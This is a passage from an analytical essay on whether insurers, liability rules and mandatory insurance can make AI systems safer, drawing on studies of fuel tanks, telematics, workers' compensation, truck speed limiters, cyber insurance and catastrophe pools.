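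In anaesthesia, insurers contributed information. From the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists had doctors read malpractice insurers' files on settled claims. In many cases, the patient had not been getting enough oxygen and nobody had noticed in time. Monitors that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath could have alerted staff. They cost hospitals some money but hardly slowed operations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits this review, the Closed Claims Project, with helping to sharply reduce deaths and make insurance easier to get. The project probably deserves only part of the credit, because the society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, when the project had barely begun, and drugs and training were also improving. Truck insurers could pool their files on serious crashes in the same way, but their adjusters would first have to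 start recording which software chose the route.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that premiums can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations. Bare steel tanks corrode, and a leak can spread into drinking water before anyone fixes it. In the late 1980s the American government began requiring tank owners to show they had at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Owners paid a flat fee, typically $100 a year per tank, and a fuel tax covered most of the rest. The fee was the same for a rusting 30-year-old tank as for a new fibreglass one.

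By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses this difference to compare the two systems over 14 years and about 236,000 tanks.

Private insurers could observe most of the factors that make a tank leak, including its age, its material and whether it had a second wall. In 2004, the large insurer Zurich charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and added 10% to 20% for a past leak. Some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks. In 1997, one insurer declined a three-tank system from 1975 that two others would cover for $3,800 and $5,610. A new system cost between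 $825 and $1,350 to insure at the time.

These differences were large enough to pay for safer equipment. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one, but over 30 years it saved premiums with a present value of more than $5,300 at 5% interest. Premiums also gave owners a reason to replace old tanks sooner. Yin and colleagues estimate that making a $100,000 replacement a year early cost an owner about $2,700, mostly in interest. For three 25-year-old tanks, doing so saved about $3,300 in premiums. In both examples, the premium saving ($\Delta P$ in the earlier decision rule) was enough on its own to exceed the cost of caution.

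The table gives the number of leaks per 100 sites in an average year.

| State | Insurance after 1995 | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, because federal rules also required better tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. That amounts to about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, this saved around $400 million.

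Half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. Their owners reduced the number of tanks in use by 16%, while the number at similar sites in Illinois hardly changed. The other half came from sites that closed. About the same proportion closed in both states, but in Michigan more of the leak-prone sites closed, and they closed sooner.

Owners might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the fine was $11,000 a day and inspectors check the ground when an owner removes a tank. A more serious problem is that Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks than its neighbours, so the federal deadline of December 1998 for protecting old tanks against corrosion could have helped it more even without private insurance. If Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage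 as the rate in Illinois, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. That is still a large effect, but it comes from a single state. Nine more states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues call for repeating the study there.

Michigan's tank owners also had insurance before the change, at a price that ignored their risk. Trout argues that insurance should be judged as a safety tool by whether it reduces harm compared with liability alone. The Michigan study doesn't test this, because it compares two kinds of insurance. But it is a useful guide for the trucking company, whose insurer charges the same for a cautious router as for an aggressive one, much as Michigan's fund charged the same for safe and risky tanks. Truck insurers would have a harder job than tank insurers, because a tank's construction doesn't change overnight and leaks were common enough to show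 which tanks were dangerous.

### Drivers under observation

Car insurers can now observe how people drive as well as what they own. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking. Customers who agreed got an immediate discount, 4.6% on average, and at renewal they received a further discount or a surcharge based on their driving score. The average renewal adjustment was a discount of about 7%.

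Jin and Vasserman had data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. They compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same periods. Claims were 23% lower in the six-month period that included monitoring. Most drivers had the device for only part of that period, so Jin and Vasserman calculate that constant monitoring would have reduced claims by about 30%. After monitoring ended, the two groups' claims followed the same trend, which makes it more likely that the device caused the difference. In *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, Lee, Li and Liu (2025) use a year-long randomized experiment at an Asian car rental firm and also find that drivers cut down on harsh driving while monitored.

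But claims rose again after the device was removed. Drivers had an incentive to be careful for a few months because the discount they earned lasted much longer. A trucking company could similarly relax its router's limits after a trial, so an insurer that wants lasting caution has to keep monitoring those limits.

The score still helped the insurer by revealing differences between drivers that age, vehicle and accident history had not. In the six months after monitoring ended, drivers with the best scores had about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while those with the worst had about 40% more. A trial of a router could similarly help an insurer tell careful firms from careless ones, even if they all behaved a little better during the trial.

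Most drivers declined the device, and only 10% to 20% completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid monitoring, because of the loss of privacy, the extra effort of driving carefully and similar drawbacks. The drivers who volunteered may have been those who found it easiest to change, so the 30% figure is probably too high for drivers in general. After accounting for these drawbacks, the programme produced a net gain of only about $13 per driver a year, nearly two-thirds of it from safer driving. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), better pricing could have raised the gain to about $21.

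Monitoring a fleet's routing software should cost less relative to the premium, because the software can record its own decisions and one policy covers many trucks. The company may still worry that those records could end up in court.

### Premiums that follow injuries

An insurer can also reward safety without knowing what produces it. Workers' compensation insurance pays for injuries at work, whether or not the employer was careless. Under experience rating, an employer with more claims than similar employers pays a higher premium, and one with fewer claims pays less. The employer can then decide how to reduce injuries, for example by buying better equipment or slowing the production line.

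*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by California's rating bureau, compared employers that had just qualified for experience rating with employers of similar size and industry that had not. In the first year, claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% more at the newly rated employers, and the difference lasted for the three years of the study.

Zhang and colleagues also followed employers whose rating went from better than average to worse than average. By the third year, these employers' claims had fallen 8% more than those of other rated employers, and 15% more in construction. Claims normally fall somewhat after a bad spell even if the employer does nothing, so Zhang and colleagues measured changes from the year after the claims that had set the new rating, when most of that fall had already happened.

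These results probably show the system at its best. The bureau was evaluating its own scheme, and it didn't check whether employers whose ratings improved became less careful. An employer can also reduce its claims by discouraging workers from reporting injuries.

Moore and Viscusi (1989) studied workplace deaths, which are harder to hide than sprained backs. They used American data from 1982 to examine how death rates varied with workers' compensation benefits. Generous benefits could encourage carelessness, but they also raise the premiums of employers whose workers get hurt. The effect of premiums appeared to be stronger, and they estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. They also found that employers recovered much of the cost of premiums by paying lower wages where benefits were higher. The death-rate estimate covers liability and insurance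 together, since employers would not owe these benefits without the system. It is also less secure than the Michigan result because it relies on differences within a single period, and no group of employers in the data switched from having the system to not having it.

Experience rating suits harms that happen often, such as back injuries and minor collisions, but it adjusts premiums slowly. A Californian employer's rating uses three years of claims and leaves out the year just before the policy starts. If a new, faster scheduling system injures workers in 2027, those injuries affect the premium from 2029 to 2031, while the savings from the faster schedule begin immediately. For a disaster that might happen once in 100 years, experience rating would raise the premium only after it happened.

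### Trucks with a top speed

Most of the measures described so far made an operation safer without making it slower. A speed limiter on a truck is closer to a cautious router, because it slows every long trip in order to prevent a few crashes.

*Speed Limiters*, a 2012 US federal study, analysed more than 15,000 crashes at 20 fleets with about 138,000 trucks. Trucks with a working limiter had about half as many of the crashes that a limiter might prevent. The limiters were set between 62 and 70 miles per hour, according to Transport Topics' *Safety Benefits, Fewer Crashes Confirmed in Federal Study of Truck Speed Limiters*.

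The exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Expediters Online reports 5 relevant crashes per 100 trucks a year without a limiter and 1.4 with one, a difference of 72%. For crashes of every kind, Heavy Duty Trucking reports 16.4 per 100 trucks without a limiter and 11 with one, but Transport Topics reports that the study found no statistically significant difference in the overall rate. Fleets also choose whether to use limiters, and those that do may have better drivers or newer trucks, so even the 50% difference may not be due entirely to the limiters.

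Truck makers have fitted speed limiters since 1992, so a fleet only has to switch them on, and the main cost is the driver's extra time. If a limiter reduces a truck's speed from 68 to 62 miles per hour over 50,000 miles of motorway a year, the trips take 71 hours longer. At $35 per hour of the driver's time, that costs about $2,500 a year.

If the limiter prevents half of the 5 relevant crashes per 100 trucks, total crashes fall by about 15%, from 16.4 to 13.9. In ATRI's figures for large fleets, premiums, self-insured losses and litigation together cost 16.6 cents per mile, which is about $14,000 a year for a truck that covers 85,000 miles. If these costs also fell by 15%, the fleet would save about $2,100 per truck, roughly $400 less than the cost of the lost time. Slower trucks also use less fuel, which could easily make up the difference.

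An insurer's discount would account for less than half of that saving. The premium is 7.6 of the 16.6 cents, so a 15% discount is worth about $970 per truck. The fleet gets the other $1,150 through $\Delta R$, because it has fewer claims and legal bills to pay itself. The federal study measured crashes, not premiums, so it provides no evidence that insurers paid fleets to slow down. A large fleet with high deductibles might choose the limiter anyway, but a small one that pays mostly through its premium would depend much more on its insurer noticing the limiter and offering a discount.

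A limiter comes this close to paying for itself because it restricts only top speed and costs almost nothing to install or check. A router's cap on driving hours has similar advantages. But if the true effect of limiters on crashes is nearer to zero, which is consistent with the overall comparison, the fleet would have only the fuel saving to offset the lost time.

### Warehouses with a faster pace

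Washington State tried the opposite approach, charging a fast operation higher premiums. Employers there buy workers' compensation from a state fund, which groups them into risk classes. Until the end of 2020, Amazon's warehouses were in the same class as ordinary warehouses. WorkCompCentral reports that injury claims at Amazon's facilities rose from 4 per 100 full-time workers in 2014 to 15 in 2018.

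In *WSR 20-24-093*, the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries split its warehouse class after its actuaries reviewed the losses of both kinds of warehouse. The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 296-17A-2103 Classification 2103* defines fulfilment centres partly by how they organize work, including their use of robotics, same-day or two-day delivery, emphasis on quick timelines, and monitoring of employees for speed. This comes unusually close to charging a premium for hard optimization, although the state based the price on injuries, not on any measure of how hard the software optimizes. An official said at the time that Amazon would be the only business in the new class.

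Washington state's proposed workers' compensation rate for 2021 was $2.17 for each hour worked at a fulfilment centre and $1.51 at other warehouses, which had been in the same class as Amazon. Amazon's rate would be 15% higher than in the previous year and 44% higher than that of the other warehouses. It would also be higher than the rates of 260 other industries, including mechanized logging, according to the Associated Press' *Washington state to boost workers' comp rates for Amazon* (2020).

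The difference of 66 cents an hour is about $1,300 a year for a full-time worker, or $3.2 million for a centre with 2,400 of them. If an hour of work costs the company $22 in wages and benefits, and slowing the pace brought injuries down to the level of ordinary warehouses, the premium saving would cover a loss of output of up to 3%. A schedule with slightly longer breaks might therefore pay for itself, but one that slowed the work by 10% would cost far more than it saved in premiums. The company would also save on sick leave and staff turnover, which could make a somewhat slower pace worthwhile.

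Washington's way of charging premiums weakens this incentive. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *L&I adopts 4.9% average increase in workers' comp rate for 2026* explains that the fund bills by hours worked because it measures a worker's exposure to injury in hours. But a worker who lifts 300 boxes in an hour is more exposed than one who lifts 200. At $2.17 an hour, the faster worker's premium is 0.7 cents per box and the slower one's is 1.1 cents. Speeding up the line therefore makes insurance cheaper per box until the extra injuries raise the rate. They should eventually do so, because the class contains only one company and its record is that company's own.

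No study has compared injuries at these centres with those elsewhere before and after the change, but the state evidently did not think the higher rate had solved the problem. In March 2022, more than a year after the rate took effect, its safety inspectors concluded that 10 of 12 processes they had examined at Amazon's centre in Kent created a serious risk of injury, and that the pace of work added to it. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022) announced a proposed fine of $60,000, an amount that the extra premium on about 45 full-time workers would exceed in a year. (Employers can appeal such citations.)

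The department later cited the Spokane centre, where about 2,400 employees had filed more than 400 claims for strained muscles and joints in three years. The announcement, *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*, also highlighted new state rules on warehouse quotas, which took effect in July 2024 and directly address the pace of work.

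## Why cyber insurance did less, and when insurers reduce harm

Fuel-tank and workers' compensation insurers could count accidents and see much of what caused them. Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking, stolen data and computer failures, have a harder job because the hazard is software that customers constantly change. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. The department hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, require them, and reward them with lower premiums.

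The cyber insurance market grew, but insurance law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that it did little to make customers more secure. They expect the same of AI insurance.

### What went wrong, and what has improved

Cyber insurers started with very little data. California passed the first American law on reporting stolen personal data in 2002, but companies could still keep most other attacks secret, and they usually did. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims did not predict new ones well. Claims for ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, jumped suddenly in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

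Trout replies that insurers have priced cyber risk well overall. The worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims against American cyber insurers that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. He blames later losses largely on the sudden shift to working from home during the pandemic. But an insurer can profit without making anyone safer, as long as it charges enough on average.

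Insurers also struggled to find out how secure each customer was. They relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, while leaving some old accounts without it. Similarly, a trucking company could say that its routing software has a cap on driving hours even if dispatchers have set the cap to show only a warning.

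Many cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year, and some get security data directly from cloud companies. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, considers this a large improvement on yearly forms. This monitoring would help less with a router, because an outside scan that can find an unprotected login page can't detect a missing limit in a company's private routing settings.

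Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry because they couldn't measure security well. So a company that spent money on better security paid about the same premium as before. An insurer that insisted on thorough testing risked losing customers to a competitor with a shorter application form.

Trout argues that even crude premiums do some good, because they rise as a company does more of a risky activity. That might slow down an AI developer that is selling its product too quickly. But crude premiums do little to protect the cyclist on the school street. A premium based on revenue doesn't change when the router uses that street, and one based on mileage falls slightly because the street is a shortcut.

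Insurers also had little evidence about which precautions worked best. Their claims files often didn't record which ones a customer had in place when it was attacked. Insurers have since agreed on a few requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that requiring multi-factor authentication much earlier could have made the ransomware surge less severe. But competition for customers had left underwriters with too little leverage to insist on it, so this suggestion supports Schwarcz and Wolff's argument as much as it counters it.

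Schwarcz and Wolff's last objection is the most serious. After an attack, the insurer often provides lawyers to oversee the investigation, and those lawyers may discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a plaintiff could use the report in court. Trout agrees, and adds that lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. After a truck crash, a lawyer might similarly advise against recording that someone had switched off the school limit. The company would be safer in court, but the next router update might leave the limit off again.

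*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured report on the causes before they settle a major claim. But under a liability policy, the insurer would be asking for evidence that could increase what it has to pay.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from this that insurers facing such risks will help customers limit their liability without doing much to reduce the harm. They make an exception for AI risks that insurers can observe and count, such as crashes involving self-driving cars. Truck crashes largely fit that exception, because they are hard to hide and no attacker is trying to get around the company's precautions. But it is much easier to hide whether the router contributed to a crash, so the objection about lawyers still applies.

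### Less harm, or safer customers?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* offers two pieces of evidence that cyber insurers do reduce losses. The first is a comparison of loss ratios (claims divided by premiums). Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the quartile with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened during the ransomware surge, from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. The paper attributes this partly to insurers that required security measures and helped customers improve.

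Choosing safer customers could produce the same pattern. Suppose every company pays a premium of $10,000, and claims average $3,000 a year for careful companies and $8,000 for careless ones. If one insurer attracts all the careful companies and its competitor insures the rest, their loss ratios are 30% and 80%, even though no company has become safer. If a wave of attacks then raises everyone's claims by 40%, the ratios become 42% and 112%. The gap grows from 50 points to 70, a 40% increase, which is about how much the real gap grew.

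Luck could also explain some of the gap, because the groups are sorted by their results, and some insurers will have a good year even if all of them are equally skilled. The paper cites two specialist insurers with low loss ratios, Beazley and Corvus, so luck is a less likely explanation for them. This doesn't show whether their customers became safer or were safer to begin with.

The second piece of evidence comes from Germany. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes it as a survey of businesses in which losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But its source, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), takes the 70% from the insurance industry and cites Bitkom, a German trade association, for the 250% rise in the economic impact of cybercrime. The two figures therefore don't compare insured and uninsured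 companies in a single survey.

In a press release, *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025), Allianz calls the difference a "resilience gap of more than 3:1", which is the ratio of the two increases. If both kinds of loss had started at 100, they would have ended at 170 and 350, so insured losses would be about half what they would have been at the wider growth rate.

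Insurance may not have caused the difference, though even a twofold effect would be impressive. The economic impact of cybercrime includes losses that no policy covers. If the insurance figure measures claims paid, stricter limits and exclusions could have held it down without making any company safer. Allianz Commercial also acknowledges that companies that buy cyber insurance tend to be more aware of risk and more willing to spend on security.

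Attackers may also have moved on to other victims. Michael Daum, Allianz's head of cyber claims, says that companies with large revenues, many personal records and weak defences are becoming harder to find, so attackers are turning to smaller, less protected companies. The specialists who respond to attacks for Allianz are busy mostly with smaller and uninsured companies. If better security only sends an attacker to an uninsured company, insured losses fall while total harm stays the same. Trucking doesn't have this problem, because a crash that a speed limit prevents doesn't happen to another carrier instead.

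Insurers' requirements have probably made some customers harder to attack. Allianz gives the example of a manufacturer with 2,000 employees, for which an attack would cost about €20,000 if staff contained it early and €20 million if they didn't. A company that installs detection software to get cover could avoid a very large loss. But neither the loss ratios nor the German figures show how many companies did this because of their insurer. A better test would track similar companies before and after some insurers imposed a requirement and others didn't, much as the Michigan study did with fuel tanks.

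Even a very effective cyber insurer would have limited influence because so much of the risk is uninsured. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that policies cover only 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach. The company bears the other 72%, so it already has a strong reason to prevent breaches, and the insurer has less to gain from helping.

### The debate over insurers as regulators

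The dispute about cyber insurance is part of an older argument about whether insurers reduce harm, which Trout reviews. In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of what regulators and courts do. Insurers assess risks, decide which safety measures are worthwhile, monitor how customers behave and investigate accidents. They have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules, such as mandatory airbags in cars.

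An insurer can gain by reducing risk, even though risk is why people buy insurance. Once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Lower claims also let it charge less than its competitors, and large customers often want help with safety as part of the service.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often have little reason to make this effort. Suppose an insurer spends $300,000 to set up and test safety limits for a fleet, and this reduces claims by $200,000 a year. After the first year, the insurer is still $100,000 short of recovering its spending. A competitor that spent nothing can offer the safer fleet a lower premium, and the first insurer must match the offer or lose the customer. They accept, though, that insurers specializing in one industry can be good at reducing losses.

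The case of Michigan's fuel-tank insurers supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument that insurance can reduce harm, but Trout cites two studies as evidence against it. One found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. The other found that insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid discrimination lawsuits and gave much less attention to making workplaces fairer. Examples alone can't show which result to expect from AI insurance, so Trout proposes a way to predict it.

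### When an insurer can outweigh moral hazard

Trout first asks why a company would be too careless without insurance. It may, for example, have too few assets to pay for a disaster or expect the government to rescue it. Competitors may be pushing it to move quickly, or its managers may underestimate rare events. If courts and customers already make the company careful enough, insurance has no carelessness to correct and can only add moral hazard.

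Whether the insurer's checks, prices and conditions would outweigh the moral hazard depends on the customer, the kind of risk, the insurer and how much competition it faces. According to people in the industry whom Trout consulted, insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million than to smaller ones. An insurer tends to learn about a new but modest risk by selling limited cover and waiting for claims, but the losses from a catastrophe would be too large for that approach.

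Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers. These people can't respond to an accident by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can. A catastrophe may also cost more than the company owns, and managers are especially likely to ignore the risk of one that has never happened.

The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Trout cites the Michigan study to support the claim that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution. The leaks in that study were common, and each cost an average of $125,000 to clean up, far below his $100 million threshold for a catastrophe.

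Nuclear power is a better example. By the 1970s insurers had estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 years of operating a reactor, which was roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated once every 20,000 years. Insurers have done much worse with disasters they had not considered, such as the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures during the pandemic.

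This is a problem for mild optimization, which mainly protects against harms that nobody has listed. An insurer is unlikely to offer a discount for preventing a harm it hasn't thought of. A verified system suits insurers better because its specification lists the harms it is meant to prevent, and engineers can check the system against each of them.

Negligence law can also give an insurer a reason to resist better technology. Suppose one insurer covers most of the carriers in a region. If half of them adopt a filter that keeps trucks away from schools, a court may decide that the other half were careless not to, as Judge Hand did with the tugs that had no working radios. The insurer would then pay more claims for the second group. Trout therefore expects insurers under negligence law to be better at bringing the worst companies up to the usual standard than at raising that standard. Under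 strict liability, the insurer would pay for crashes near schools whether or not the carrier was careless, so it would have more reason to promote the filter.

### A warehouse, a power grid and a purchasing agent

A system that schedules warehouse work mainly endangers the people who work there. It may set a pace that strains their backs or send too many forklifts down one aisle. An insurer can observe hours, picking rates and injuries without understanding the software. A warehouse with 2,000 workers and 10 injuries a year per 100 workers would have about 200 claims a year. If a slower schedule reduced claims by a quarter, the insurer could probably distinguish the change from luck within a year or two.

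Under Trout's framework, these accidents are too small and too frequent to be where insurers can reduce harm the most. But the insurer could still achieve much of the reduction that is possible, because workers' compensation premiums rise and fall with injuries, whoever was at fault. Trout notes that after American law made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery was also improving, so insurers weren't responsible for the whole decline. They would have more trouble preventing a rare accident, such as an overloaded rack collapsing, and would need inspections to do it.

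A system that controls a power grid could harm millions of people at once. The utility's customers usually can't switch to another grid after a blackout, and other people who are harmed, such as drivers at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, may have no contract with the utility. The damage could exceed what the utility can pay, and its managers may expect the government to help. Of the three uses, this one has the largest gap in incentives for insurance to correct.

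An insurer could also learn a lot about such a system before anything went wrong. The insurer's engineers could read the safety limits, replay past storms in a simulator and count how often the safety filter blocks a dangerous action. If that number rose after an update, the optimizer might be pushing harder against its limits. A policy worth hundreds of millions of dollars would justify the cost of these checks.

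But an insurer has no reason to help prevent a loss it won't have to pay for. Many cyber insurers already exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, and they may well exclude failures of AI that controls it. American utilities are also often legally protected from claims over ordinary outages, so a liability insurer would lose little from a blackout.

A general-purpose purchasing agent might order both printer paper and industrial solvent. Its mistakes, such as buying unwanted goods or paying a fraudster, would mostly cost the company that uses it, so the company already has good reason to be careful. Insurance might weaken that reason. Mistakes could still harm outsiders if, for instance, the agent bought counterfeit brake parts for the company's trucks.

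The insurer could check spending caps, lists of approved suppliers and records of past orders, but these would be of little help in predicting what the agent will buy next. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a "rule of two", under which an agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. A purchasing agent normally needs all three, because it reads suppliers' messages, sees the company's budget and places orders. The company could keep to the rule by having a person approve each order, but this would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

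Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism fits this agent best, because its tasks vary, its software changes often, and fraudsters will adapt to its defences as hackers did. The company can protect itself more cheaply by limiting how much the agent may spend without approval. With a cap of $5,000 per order and $20,000 per day, even a clever fraudster could take only $20,000 before someone had a chance to notice.

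## Mandates, mutual insurers and certification as remedies

Private insurance can do little to make a grid controller safer if no insurer will cover its failures. Lawmakers could respond by requiring insurance, charging firms for risks that nobody can insure, or giving certified systems an advantage in court. Most proposals target frontier developers, the few companies building the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Some would also apply to firms that run trucks, warehouses or grids.

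### Making firms insure

The small carrier described earlier, with $5 million in assets, had no financial reason to spend $20,000 a year on halving its 0.2% yearly chance of a $30 million crash. If the law made it insure the full $30 million, a fair premium would be $60,000 a year, or $30,000 with the precaution, so the carrier would gain $10,000 a year by taking the precaution. American truckers must already carry liability insurance, so lawmakers would only have to raise the required amount. But the carrier gains only if its insurer notices the precaution and charges less for it.

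The carrier would also be worse off. Its own expected losses used to be $10,000 a year, and now it would pay $50,000 for the premium and the precaution together. For a fleet with $3 million in revenue, the extra $40,000 is 1.3% of revenue, more than the average truckload carrier's operating margin. There is a case for making the carrier pay this cost, because crash victims had been bearing it without agreeing to, but some small carriers would close.

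Trout compares two possible mandates for AI companies. Under a broad mandate, many developers and users would carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects insurers to compete for this business, exclude catastrophes where they can, and wait for claims instead of studying the risk. The largest firms would use a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. These firms would pay their own claims, and their captives would be unlikely to overrule them on safety.

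Trout prefers a narrow mandate that would require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Pure captives would not count, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might cover several hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5%. He thinks the private market would probably fail to offer cover much above $500 million.

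Developers would then need a new insurer. Trout proposes encouraging them to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, and threatening to make the insurance industry set up a more expensive joint pool if they refuse. The mutual or pool would probably be the only insurer for these risks, so no competitor could take its customers after it had paid to make them safer. A mutual would also return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers.

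But shared ownership doesn't make each member careful. In an earlier example, a trucking company gained $50,000 by removing its cap on driving hours, while its insurer lost $200,000. Suppose the insurer is a mutual of 50 similar carriers that charges them all the same premium. The company's share of the $200,000 loss is only $4,000, so it still gains $46,000 by removing the cap. To discourage this, the mutual would have to inspect its members' routers and charge careless members more. Trout argues mutuals tend to do this better than other insurers, because members know the business and put pressure on one another.

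Trout's mandate would not apply to trucking companies, but they could form a mutual insurer voluntarily, as the New England mill owners did. They could pool their crash records and pay for one set of tests of routing software. The main obstacle may be that competitors would have to let a common insurer see how they plan their routes.

A mandate would do much less for a power grid. Weil and Arnold point out that compulsory insurance can't make companies pay for harm they aren't legally liable for. If a utility is protected from claims over outages, insurance against them costs almost nothing and gives it no reason to buy a cautious controller. Lawmakers would have to change the liability rules first, or a regulator could require the safety limits directly. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, likewise doesn't expect mandatory insurance to replace regulation fully.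 He thinks it can make regulation easier by revealing which risks are large and which designs are safe.

### Sharing the largest losses

The Price-Anderson Act, a US law from 1957, divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, private insurers cover about the first $500 million. If an accident at any reactor costs more, all the operators contribute to a second layer of about $13 billion, and the government backs both layers.

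CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for catastrophic AI losses, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes. This would make more money available to pay a court judgment and give each firm a stake in how careful its rivals are.

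The layered scheme could also reduce what the firm at fault pays. Suppose one of ten developers causes a $10.5 billion disaster and has $6 billion in assets. On its own, it would lose everything and leave victims $4.5 billion short. Under the scheme, insurers pay the first $500 million and each developer pays $1 billion. Victims are fully compensated, but the developer at fault loses only a sixth of its assets. Its nine rivals each have $1 billion at stake, but they may have little power over how it runs its systems. The scheme would preserve more of the incentive for caution if the firm at fault had to pay a larger share.

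Utilities that run AI controllers could form a pool of the same kind. Whether it rewarded caution would depend on how it set its fees. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the US government charged nuclear operators for its own cover by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. Operators couldn't lower the fee by running an existing plant more safely. A grid fee based on megawatts would have the same defect. The pool could also fail if all its members used the same controller, because a single fault could leave them all facing claims at once.

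Trout proposes requiring developers to buy government cover for each large training run, at a price that depends on the risk estimated in a survey of experts. Respondents would earn more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, which encourages honesty if most others answer honestly. The government could exclude a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. A similar survey could compare two grid controllers, and the utility would save money by choosing the cautious one if experts judged it safer. Trout says the method needs more testing, and experts may know little about a particular utility's settings.

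Government money can weaken the incentive to take care. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation may spread losses across society while companies keep the profits. The US programme that shares terrorism losses with insurers is in practice a subsidy, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout replies that a government can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, so companies already have a free backstop and charging for it would be an improvement. That seems right for a power grid, since no government would leave one shut down. But a flat fee would raise money without rewarding the utility for using a safer controller.

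Congress would also have to define which disasters qualify. CSIS gives the example of the drug company Merck, which spent years fighting its insurers over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. Lawyers could argue for just as long about whether a storm or an optimizer caused a blackout. A warehouse has little need for any of this, because ordinary insurance can pay for its worst likely accident.

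### Charging small accidents for larger risks

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, starts from the fact that no court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible. He would have courts charge for the risk earlier, when the same system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The company would pay the victim's losses plus punitive damages, an extra sum meant to deter. Weil gives a formula for this sum in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

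$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

$N$ is the expected harm from the system that nobody could compensate. $C_P$ is this victim's loss, and $C_T$ is the total expected loss that the company can compensate. $E_P$ measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve such injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe. $E_A$ is the average of this measure over all compensable harm.

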